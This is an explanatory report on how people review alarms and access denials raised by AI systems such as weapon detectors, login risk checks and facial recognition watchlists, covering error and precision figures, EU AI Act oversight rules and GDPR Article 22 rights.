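# Human review and explanation of AI-triggered alarms and access denials

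## How AI systems raise alarms and refuse entry, and how their errors are counted

Schools, shops, police forces and employers now use software that scans camera images and login attempts for possible threats. Some of this software raises alarms. For example, a program detects a possible gun in a camera image, and police head to the building. Other software refuses entry. It matches a shopper's face to a list of unwanted customers, or rates a login as suspicious, and the person can't get in. Both kinds of software flag harmless cases and miss real threats, so most organisations that use them have a person review the output before it takes effect. How much that person can correct depends heavily on the stage at which they review it and on how many of the alerts they see are wrong.

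An *alert* is a signal from an automated system that something needs attention. *Escalation* means passing an alert to someone who can act on it, or starting the response, such as by calling the police. An *access denial* refuses a person entry to a place, an account or a service. *Operators* receive and handle alerts, and a *reviewer* is an operator who confirms or cancels alerts or denials. A *false alarm* is an alert without a real threat, or a denial without grounds. A *miss* is a real threat that raises no alert, or whose alert a reviewer wrongly cancels.

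### An alarm, from camera to police call

ZeroEyes, an American vendor, publishes a step-by-step account of how its system detects guns on camera. The software runs on security cameras that the customer already owns. According to ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the gun must be in plain view, not concealed or holstered, and must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, in adequate light. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame, that is about 2,000 pixels, or a patch roughly 45 pixels square. A gun that doesn't meet these conditions is a miss even before the software processes the image.

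A detector of this kind gives each qualifying object a score that rises with its resemblance to the guns in the detector's training pictures. A score at or above a preset threshold produces an alert. At ZeroEyes, the alert goes to the company's own monitoring centre, where a military veteran or former police officer sees the picture with a green box around the suspected gun. The operator enhances the picture, then either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the alert as a false positive. The button sends the alert to the phones and desktops of local staff and police, and operators also telephone the site and the emergency call centre. ZeroEyes says an operator can check the enhanced picture in under a second, and that notification can follow verification in as little as three to five seconds. These are the vendor's best-case figures, and a second is little time to judge a blurry object in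 someone's hand.

Omnilert, a competing vendor, lets customers send alerts to its own monitoring centres, their own staff or a third party, according to its *Verification & Escalation*. Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification* says reviewers get a full still image, a close-up, a short video clip and a map, and can then call police, lock doors and sound alarms with one tap. The video may matter most, since a still can hide what a person is doing with an object.

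The school system of Baltimore County, Maryland, runs Omnilert on over 7,000 cameras and reviews the alerts in house. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive copies of alerts and cancellations "for awareness", and they can also contact the police. At Kenwood High School in October 2025, reviewers cancelled an alert within about two minutes, but the principal still reported it to the school's police officer, and officers came. Everyone who receives an alert also has to receive any correction and understand what it means.

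### A refusal, from login to locked account

A login check works the same way. When someone signs in to an organisation's Microsoft account, a program called Entra ID Protection estimates the sign-in risk, which Microsoft defines as the probability that the request does not come from the account's owner. Departures from a user's normal behaviour can count as risky. The program sends a risk level (low, medium or high) to a second program, Conditional Access, which applies the organisation's rule without anyone reviewing the attempt first. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* gives the example of a rule that requires a second proof of identity when the risk is medium or high. A stricter rule blocks the login outright.

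Users mostly have to correct errors themselves. Microsoft concedes that blocking sometimes stops legitimate users, and recommends rules that let people clear the risk through multifactor authentication, such as a prompt on a registered phone. They must have registered beforehand, because the same policy prevents anyone from registering during a risky session, in case that person is a thief. A real owner who has not registered needs an administrator. Microsoft's *Identify and remediate risks by using identity protection APIs* shows how an organisation can dismiss a user's risk after a block.

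At a physical door, the system's input is a face. Software finds the face in a picture, turns its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with others in a database to produce a similarity score, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Some British police systems disregard scores below a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand grocery company, tested facial recognition in 25 supermarkets in 2024, using lists of people who had engaged in seriously harmful behaviour. Two trained staff members had to verify each alert before anyone acted on it, according to MinterEllison's *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial*.

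### Where the person stands

Under *prior review*, the action happens only after a reviewer confirms it. The ZeroEyes dispatch button and the supermarket rule both work this way. Under a *veto window*, the action goes ahead unless a reviewer cancels it within a set time. For example, a panel might call the police 30 seconds after an alert if nobody has pressed "cancel". Under *later review*, the system acts at once and a reviewer checks the action afterwards, as when an administrator unblocks an account the next morning.

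Prior review and a veto window differ most clearly when the reviewer does nothing, perhaps because two alerts came at once or a phone had no signal. The police then come under a veto window but not under prior review. Their absence is a relief if the object was an umbrella, but a disaster if it was a rifle. A veto window therefore protects people only to the extent that somebody is likely to look in time, and a window too short for a careful look amounts to later review.

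Product descriptions don't reliably show which arrangement a site has, because that depends on the customer's settings. Omnilert promises to always keep a human in the loop, but it also offers to deliver alerts "verified or unverified". Its *Commercial Security Systems* describes response plans that can lock doors and notify police at the same time as the alert goes to staff. An auditor has to check the settings for each action, because a site could sensibly lock its doors at once but hold the police call until a reviewer has checked the alert.

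Whether human review comes before action also depends on what counts as the action. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), written for a trial of live facial recognition on public streets, rules out automated decisions and treats alerts as lines of enquiry that trained officers review before they engage anyone. The force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* adds that officers weigh the similarity score, the two images and the conditions, then may speak to the person to confirm who they are, and that an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Human review therefore comes before any arrest, but for a wrongly matched passer-by, the conversation with police is already a consequence, and the only review before it was an officer's look at the alert.

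### Moving the threshold

Scores for real threats and harmless events overlap. A phone at an odd angle can score higher than a pistol in poor light, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. For a threshold *t*, the detection rate is the share of real threats that score *t* or more, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. Raising *t* can lower either rate but never increase it. Reducing false alarms therefore means missing more real threats, unless somebody improves the cameras, the software or the watchlist.

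In 2024, British police raised the match threshold for the algorithm that compares images of suspects with photographs in the Police National Database after an incident. The National Physical Laboratory had found that the algorithm would return more false matches for some demographic groups at the old threshold. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the higher threshold reduced both false positives and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November, then lowered the threshold again that month in response to feedback from officers.

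Foodstuffs, by contrast, raised its threshold from 90% to 92.5% after false positives had harmed two people, and kept it there, MinterEllison reports. Microsoft describes the same trade-off for logins. A rule that acts only on high-risk logins interrupts fewer users but may let in an attacker whose login is rated medium risk.

ZeroEyes says it puts detection ahead of limiting false positives because its analysts filter them out. That is a reasonable design if the analysts are good and have time. It also means that the software's setting determines the analysts' workload, so a named person should be responsible for choosing it. For the British database, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The Home Office issues no guidance on the threshold.

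A 90% threshold is a minimum similarity score, not a 90% chance that an alert is right. In the supermarket trial, where every alert had met a threshold of 90% or 92.5%, staff confirmed 1,208 of 1,742 alerts (69%), according to figures from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. The chance that an alert is right depends on how rare the wanted people are among everyone who walks in, which the score does not reflect.

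### One million events

Suppose a system processes one million events, of which 100 are real threats. The *base rate*, the share of events that are real threats, is then 1 in 10,000. The system detects 95% of the threats and flags only 0.1% of the harmless events, so it appears to perform very well.

- Of the 100 threats, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 999,900 harmless events, it flags 0.1%, or about 1,000.
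- It therefore raises about 1,095 alerts, of which 95 are true.

*Precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is 95 / 1,095, or about 8.7%. More than nine alerts in ten are false. In general, with base rate *p*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so raising *d* to 100% increases precision only to 9.1%. Lowering the false alarm rate to about 0.01% would make roughly half the alerts true. If the same system moved to a place with ten threats per million events, its precision would fall below 1% without any change in the software.

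None of this shows in overall accuracy. The system above classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but a system that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly while missing every threat.

With a higher threshold, detection might drop to 80% and the false alarm rate to 0.01% (these figures are invented). Reviewers would then get 80 true alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of 44%. Their work would shrink by five-sixths, but the number of missed threats would rise from five to 20. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, which can't be determined from the software's properties.

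### The same errors over different denominators

Western Australia's police ran their street trial from June 22 to October 31, 2026. By the force's final count, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and the system generated 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is correct as a share of faces scanned, and presents it as a sign of high accuracy. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%, more than 4,700 times as large. Interim figures from about three months in show a similar gap. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives 905,117 faces, 209 alerts and 8 errors, which is 0.0009% of scans and 3.8% of alerts.

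Both rates are correct. The rate per scan, about 1 in 153,000, is a passer-by's risk of being wrongly matched, while the rate per alert, about 1 in 32, is the chance that an alert an officer is looking at is wrong. Anyone designing or auditing a human check needs the rate per alert, but press releases often give a different one.

Whether false alerts are divided by scans or by total alerts can reverse the ranking of two systems. POST reports 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police in London in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true. It gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which implies roughly three million scans. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police made more than 500,000 scans at London railway stations in 2026 and had a single alert, which was false. The British Transport Police rate is therefore lower per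 scan, at under 0.0002%, but higher per alert, at 100% compared with about 0.5% for the Metropolitan Police.

| Deployment | Scans | Alerts | Wrong or unconfirmed | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia police, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | about 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Foodstuffs supermarkets, 2024 | 225,972,004 | 1,742 | 534 | 0.0002% | 31% |
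| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | under 0.0002% | 100% |

The supermarkets and the railway police have the best records in the table per scan but the worst per alert. The supermarket row needs some caution, because an unconfirmed alert is not always wrong and the scans include the same shoppers many times. One alert is also far too few to judge any system by. But the base rate explains much of the pattern. Western Australia had about 205 correct alerts per million scans, and the supermarkets had about 5.

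Western Australia's precision of 97% is also far above the 8.7% in the million-event example. The force's rate of false alarms per scan was about 150 times lower than the example's 0.1%, and people on its list were at least twice as common as the example's threats. Precision depends on rates like these, so it is not always low, and a buyer can demand the figures before signing a contract.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued, in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), that the Australian trial's true error rate will emerge only when courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested, and that it would be 50% if half of them escaped conviction. However, if the camera correctly matches someone with an outstanding warrant and a court later acquits them, that is not a recognition error. Rowlings is asking whether the arrests were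 worth making, which is a fair question, but the alert count can't answer it. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest and that each ended in a conversation. In London, BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports, officers did not stop four of the ten people whom the system had flagged wrongly. Eight of the ten were Black, which an average over millions of scans would not show, though ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups.

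None of these published figures includes misses. Nobody knows how many people on the Western Australian list walked past the cameras without an alert. The force says it uses a conservative threshold to keep incorrect alerts down, so it presumably missed some people in keeping them to 3.1%. To find out how many, it would have to send people whose faces are on the list past the cameras and count those who trigger no alert.

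Counts of false alarms depend on the notes that staff keep. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post on a civil liberties site, Sagen found up to 13 cases in the New Zealand regulator's inquiry report in which the staff check had failed, plus 104 in which store notes left the match or the approach unclear. The total of 117 potential failures is an upper bound, but on the 1,736 alerts in that count it leaves a failure rate anywhere between 0.7% and 6.7%, which is too wide a range to guide management. In weapon detection, the count also depends on which alerts are included. ZeroEyes reports over 1,000 verified dispatches for actual weapons, but says only that false positives vary greatly with activity in view. A vendor could truthfully advertise almost no false alarms by counting only the alerts that leave its monitoring centre, and a customer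 who reviews alerts in house would then see far more than advertised.

Precision also affects how reviewers respond to alerts. In the million-event example, a reviewer dismisses ten or eleven false alerts for every real one and so risks *alarm fatigue*, which means responding more slowly or less often after many false alarms. A London officer who sees one wrong alert in about 200 faces the opposite risk, *over-reliance* (or automation bias), which means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. An *explanation*, which is information given with an alert or a denial about why the system produced it, may help a reviewer avoid both problems. The green box on the ZeroEyes operator's screen is about the most minimal explanation possible, since it shows where to look but not why the system scored that shape as a gun.

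## What the EU AI Act requires, and which alarm and access systems it covers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024 and will require human oversight of some systems that raise alarms or refuse entry. The oversight rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so anyone planning a human check in the EU has to classify the system first. For example, a ceiling camera that checks a shop for banned customers is very probably high-risk, but a camera at a stadium gate that checks for banned fans probably isn't.

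The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A gun-detection vendor is a provider, and a school that runs the software is a deployer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation takes on the provider's much heavier duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose.

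### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and essential services.

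Annex III matters most for alarm and access systems. Wireless cameras and alarm panels are radio equipment, which one of the Annex I laws regulates, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed most of the grounds for classifying them as high-risk under Annex I. An outside assessment that concerns only radio interference, with no bearing on health and safety, no longer counts toward that classification.

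The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, give the most detailed reading of Annex III. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the comment period was extended to 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December. The guidelines are not law, but national authorities will probably start from them, so an organisation that classifies a system differently should record its reasons.

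### Faces at a distance and faces at a gate

Point 1(a) of Annex III covers *remote biometric identification*. The European Commission reads this as covering only systems that are meant to establish who someone is from bodily or behavioural features, do so without the person's active involvement (typically at a distance), and compare the person with a reference database. The entry does not cover *biometric verification*, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

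The draft has no example of a shop watchlist, but a ceiling camera that compares every shopper with a list of banned people meets all three conditions. Two of the Commission's examples are similar: surveillance cameras in the ceilings of metro stations, and a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a camera on private property. A sign at the shop door doesn't change this, because in the Commission's view people must take part, for instance by consciously stepping up to a sensor, and not just be informed.

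That test puts many access systems outside point 1(a). The Commission's examples include face checks for secure areas in office buildings, for ports and for dangerous machinery. A system at a power plant entrance is outside even if it compares each face with everyone on the list of permitted staff, so the number of templates doesn't matter. The Commission also excludes a stadium gate, even one that checks faces against a list of banned people, because visitors must actively step in front of the camera to get in. If the stadium uses cameras in its walls to identify offenders after an incident, the system is high-risk.

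The stadium example is hard to reconcile with the reason for the exclusion. Recital 17, one of the Act's introductory explanatory paragraphs, justifies leaving out verification systems on the ground that they are likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights. That is plausible for an employee who enrolled in a door system and can call a colleague if it fails, but less so for a fan who never enrolled and misses the match because they resemble someone on a ban list.

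The draft also seems to contradict itself. The Commission says a border gate performs remote biometric identification if it compares the traveller's face with a criminal database as well as the passport, even though the traveller stands in front of the camera just as actively as the football fan does. Until the Commission resolves this, a shop that moves its watchlist check from a ceiling camera to a turnstile can cite the stadium example, but it would be taking a legal risk.

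Stricter rules apply to police. The Act prohibits them from using real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. A street trial like the one in Western Australia would have had to fit one of those exceptions. To search recorded footage for a particular suspect, police generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review.

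### Fire alarms, fences and logins

Point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 gives fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example, and says that a component used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component.

The European Commission narrows the entry considerably by adding the condition that a member state must have designated the operator as a *critical entity* under the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of such entities. An AI fire alarm in a designated cloud provider's data centre is therefore high-risk, but the same alarm in a law firm's server room is not, at least under point 2. Designation can be confidential, so the vendor may not know which customers are designated. The Commission says a designated operator can demand a compliant system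 in its contract without disclosing its status.

The draft predates the July amendment, which defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. A fire alarm clearly meets that definition.

The Commission's draft is less clear about perimeter security. For electricity supply, it lists cameras, radar and drone control that directly protect a site's perimeter as high-risk. Elsewhere, however, it excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, who surely include intruders. A camera that detects armed intruders at a power station could therefore be either high-risk or excluded. The same is true of the station's face gate, which is not covered by point 1(a) but might be covered by point 2 as part of the perimeter.

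The cybersecurity exclusion covers most account locks. The Commission's examples of systems outside point 2 include tools that detect unauthorised access and tools that monitor an energy company's network for intrusions. A login check such as Microsoft's has the same purpose. Outside critical infrastructure, no other entry clearly covers it either. Point 5(b) covers systems that score people's creditworthiness, which a bank isn't doing when it locks an account, and it has an exception for detecting financial fraud.

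The Commission treats systems that flag possible fraud in public benefit claims as high-risk under point 5(a), because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A welfare agency that locks accounts based on such flags can't avoid this classification by calling the lock a cybersecurity measure.

### Summoning the police

Annex III doesn't mention weapon detection. The European Commission says point 1(a) doesn't apply to software that searches images for objects such as weapons without using biometric data. Point 3(d), on education, covers detecting prohibited behaviour by students, but only during tests. The only other point that might apply is 5(d), which covers AI that evaluates emergency calls made by people, or that dispatches emergency services, including police, or sets priorities among them.

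A weapon detector raises an alert without an emergency call. The Commission says that a system that reports emergencies this way falls under point 5(d) only if its provider specifically intends it to decide when or where to send responders. The Commission's closest example to a weapon detector is a wildfire system that predicts how a fire will spread and then either automatically triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to send them. That system is high-risk even though it only supports human staff. A system that gives early warning of possible disasters is not high-risk if it has no link to dispatch.

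Most weapon detectors seem to fall between these two examples. The "dispatch" button at ZeroEyes only sends an alert, and the police still decide whether to send a patrol. If that is all a system does, it is probably outside point 5(d). A detector connected to a police control room so that an alert sends the nearest car would be much closer to the wildfire system. A product that sends unreviewed alerts straight to police who in practice always come is harder to classify. A European buyer should ask the vendor to state in writing whether dispatch is part of the system's intended purpose, because the classification depends on how the provider defines that purpose.

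### Why a reviewer does not take a system out of the class

According to the European Commission, a high-risk system doesn't become low-risk because a person makes the final decision. Its class depends on its purpose, which adding a reviewer doesn't change. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If oversight removed a system from that class, providers could avoid all the other high-risk requirements by meeting this one.

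There is a narrower way out. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it only

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into fixed categories;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions; or
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

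Human involvement can only help to show that a system's task is this limited. For example, the Commission would exempt a tool that interprets weather data to help position firefighters before an emergency, because analysts and a commander then make the assessment. It would not exempt a tool that marks waiting emergency calls as life-threatening, even though a human call-taker decides what to do about each one. This is because the tool has already evaluated the individual call, and its evaluation influences what the call-taker does.

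A watchlist match also evaluates an individual case, since the guard learns from it that this shopper is probably a particular banned person, so it would be difficult to present the match as preparation. The exemption is also unavailable for any system that *profiles* people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their behaviour or reliability. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which a deployer can check before buying.

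### Five systems sorted

| System | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop watchlist on ceiling cameras | Covered by point 1(a) | Shoppers take no active part in the identification |
| Data-centre fire alarm | Covered by point 2 | A member state must have designated the operator as a critical entity |
| Office face gate | Not covered | Staff present themselves to the camera to get in |
| Account lock | Not covered | It serves only cybersecurity or fraud detection |
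| Weapon detector | Unclear | Whether the provider intends it to decide when or where police go |

A second use can change any of these answers. If an employer also uses an AI system to evaluate workers' behaviour from the office gate's records, that use falls under point 4(b), on managing workers.

Data protection law and Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, still apply to systems outside the class. Since the July amendment, Article 4 has required providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures that support their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. An office with a face-checking gate must take some steps to train its guards, but the Act doesn't require it to let them override the gate.

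### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 contains the main oversight rules for high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs, which mostly concern how the provider designs the system.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people effectively oversee the system while it is in use, including a suitable interface. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. At Kenwood High School, a principal passed on an alert that reviewers had already cancelled, so a vendor selling a high-risk alarm system in Europe would now have good reason to foresee this happening again.

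Paragraph 3 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a button someone must press to confirm an alarm before it goes out. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a minimum number of reviewers per shift.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

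- (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it for malfunctions. A reviewer of gun alerts, for instance, should know that the software can't detect a holstered gun.
- (b) Remain aware of the tendency towards over-reliance.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. Someone who reads a 90% similarity score as a 90% chance of a match is not doing so.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
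- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The safe state in item (e) depends on the system. Stopping a face-matching camera is fairly harmless, but stopping a fire alarm leaves people unprotected, and stopping a door controller leaves a door either locked or open. The provider and deployer have to decide in advance whether locked or open is safer, and the answer may differ between a fire exit and a server room.

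Paragraph 4 doesn't require prior review, and only paragraph 5 explicitly says that an action must wait. An overseer who can reverse an action the next morning has the power described in item (d). A deployer could therefore argue that a veto window, or even later review, is proportionate for a minor and reversible action. The argument would be much weaker for an action that sends armed police, because cancelling it afterwards doesn't undo the encounter, but the deployer has to infer this from general words like "effectively" and "commensurate".

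### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification under point 1(a). The deployer may take no action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For a shop watchlist, this presumably means that guards can't approach the shopper or remove them before then. Foodstuffs had a similar rule in its trial in New Zealand, where EU law doesn't apply.

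The word "separately" suggests that the second person can't just endorse the first person's answer. Recital 73 makes the rule easier to follow by allowing both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. An automatic log entry for each verification can be enough. A shop could comply by having one employee check at the store and another at a remote centre. The second check can satisfy the law even if it doesn't catch many errors.

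The exception to the two-person requirement covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate for the use in question. Where a country uses the exception, police could stop someone after one officer's check, while a supermarket would need two people before approaching a suspected shoplifter. The practical reason is that an officer on patrol may have no colleague available to check a match before the person walks away. But a wrong police stop can do more harm than a wrong approach by a shop guard.

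The boundary of point 1(a) matters even more here. If the final guidelines keep the stadium example, each match that ceiling cameras make against a ban list will need two confirmations, while a match against the same list at a turnstile will need none under the AI Act. Venues would then have a reason to move their cameras to the gate. Visitors would at least know that a camera was checking them, but anyone it wrongly matched would have less protection.

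### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources in carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

Authority is probably the easiest of these to get wrong. A guard who may cancel an alert on the screen but needs a manager's permission to unlock the door doesn't have authority over the refusal. Support would reasonably include enough time per alert, a colleague to take over during breaks, and access to the video as well as the still image. The Act sets no numerical requirements for any of this, such as a maximum number of alerts per hour, a minimum viewing time or a number of training hours, so a deployer has to work these out from the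 provider's instructions and its own experience.

The two articles also depend on each other. Well-trained reviewers can't do much with a blurry thumbnail and three seconds to decide, and a good interface helps little if the night guard using it is also answering the phones. An auditor would have to look at both, even though different organisations are responsible for them.

### When the duties begin

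None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The shop watchlist and the data-centre fire alarm fall under Annex III, so the 2027 date applies to them.

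Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units, and neither it nor its customers have to meet the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private deployers have no such end date. A shop chain could buy a watchlist system in 2029 that never had to satisfy Article 14, if the model was on the market before December 2027 and the vendor hasn't significantly changed it. Face-matching software tends to get frequent updates, so the exemption will often depend on whether retraining the matching algorithm counts as a significant change.

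Providers also lack a *harmonised standard* on oversight, which is a technical standard officially recognised by the EU. A provider that follows one can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to Data Protection Report, draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for public comment in May 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard has since been published and the rest are still in development. The European standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. For now, a provider has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means and defend that decision later.

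### Awareness without proof

Article 14 arguably requires too little to address over-reliance. Item (b) requires that the system enable its overseers to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. But people can be aware of a bias and still have it, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to show that reviewers catch the system's errors.

A reviewer who confirmed every alert in the Western Australian trial without looking would have been right 97% of the time but would have caught none of the nine errors. That record would look excellent to anyone who counted only correct decisions. Under the EU rules, a training slide on automation bias and a working "cancel" button would largely satisfy paragraph 4 on paper, even with such a reviewer.

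A defender of the Act can reply that other provisions add to item (b). Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, which is a demand about results. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they set in advance, and the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. A fixed pass mark would also be hard to write into law, because a reviewer who sees ten alerts a year will fail in different ways from one who sees 500 a day, and vendors don't control how customers staff their night shifts.

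This is a fair answer for providers. If a vendor's own tests show that reviewers can't spot false matches in the time its interface allows, the vendor will struggle to call the system effectively overseen. The answer works less well for deployers, who hold most of the evidence about what reviewers do, including staff rotas, the decision on each alert and what happened afterwards. Article 26 requires deployers to appoint capable people and monitor the system's operation, but it doesn't expressly require them to measure how often reviewers correct the system.

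The missing standard or the Commission's guidelines could fill this gap without changing the Act, for example by recommending that deployers regularly test reviewers with alerts whose correct answer is known. Until one of them does, a deployer can comply with the oversight rules without knowing whether its reviewers would notice a wrong match.

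## The rights of a person whom an automated system has refused

In the EU, the main law that a customer with a locked account can invoke personally is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The AI Act's oversight rules instead set out what providers must build and whom deployers must appoint. The GDPR covers automated use of personal data whether or not the AI Act treats the system as high-risk, so it applies to face-recognition gates in offices and account locks that the oversight rules probably don't cover. Its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the bank, employer or shop.

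### The parts of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, the SCHUFA case) that this is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

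The CJEU interprets *decision* broadly to include any measure with the necessary effect, and even a calculated probability can qualify. A temporary lock or a gate that stays shut should easily count as a decision.

A decision is *solely automated* if no person took a meaningful part in it. An action therefore falls outside Article 22 if a person genuinely reviewed it beforehand, but not if the review came only after the software had made the decision. With a veto window, the answer may depend on whether anyone looked in time. If a reviewer examined the alert and let the action proceed, a person arguably took part, but if nobody did, the decision was solely automated.

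The condition about effects is the vaguest. Ending a contract has a legal effect. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives recruitment without human involvement and automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 also list as factors how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something important.

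A decision that meets all these conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. That intervention comes after the refusal, so it doesn't show that a human made the original decision.

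Article 22(4) also bars these automated decisions from relying on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, as in face matching, unless the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it.

### A bank account, a work gate and a shop door

Suppose fraud software locks a bank customer's account on Friday evening and nobody checks the lock until Monday. The software decided alone, and a weekend without money for food is plausibly a significant effect, though a lock that the customer can clear in a minute with a code on their phone plausibly isn't. The SCHUFA judgment sets no minimum duration for a lock to count as a significant effect.

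The Dutch Data Protection Authority has taken a strict view of temporary blocks. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The violations included temporary blocks for suspected fraud, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. The effect was significant because blocked drivers couldn't earn money through the platform. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

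The bank could also claim an exception by arguing that instant locks are necessary for a secure account or that the law authorises them. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service as possible purposes of such a law. EU payment law allows banks to block cards on suspicion of fraud but doesn't expressly allow software to do it alone, so it's unclear whether that law is enough for the exception.

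If a facial recognition gate keeps a worker off a building site, the worker may lose a day's pay, and the Dutch authority's reasoning about income would then apply fairly directly. If a guard can check the worker's badge and open the gate within five minutes, the effect is trivial. Whether the software is lawful could therefore depend on whether the gate is staffed. Because the gate uses biometric data, the employer would probably need explicit consent, and employees can't consent freely if they fear for their jobs. Offering a badge as an equally convenient alternative would help make their consent free.

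The shopper's case is the least settled. A guard usually acts on the match, so much depends on what the guard does before turning the shopper away. How seriously the refusal affects the shopper is also debatable. Losing access to one of four supermarkets on a street is an annoyance, but a ban from every branch of a chain, or from the only pharmacy in a village, is more serious. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", and so presumably other processing too. A shop would therefore seem to have a weak argument if it claimed that face matching falls outside the article because it only identifies people, while Recital 71 describes decisions that evaluate them.

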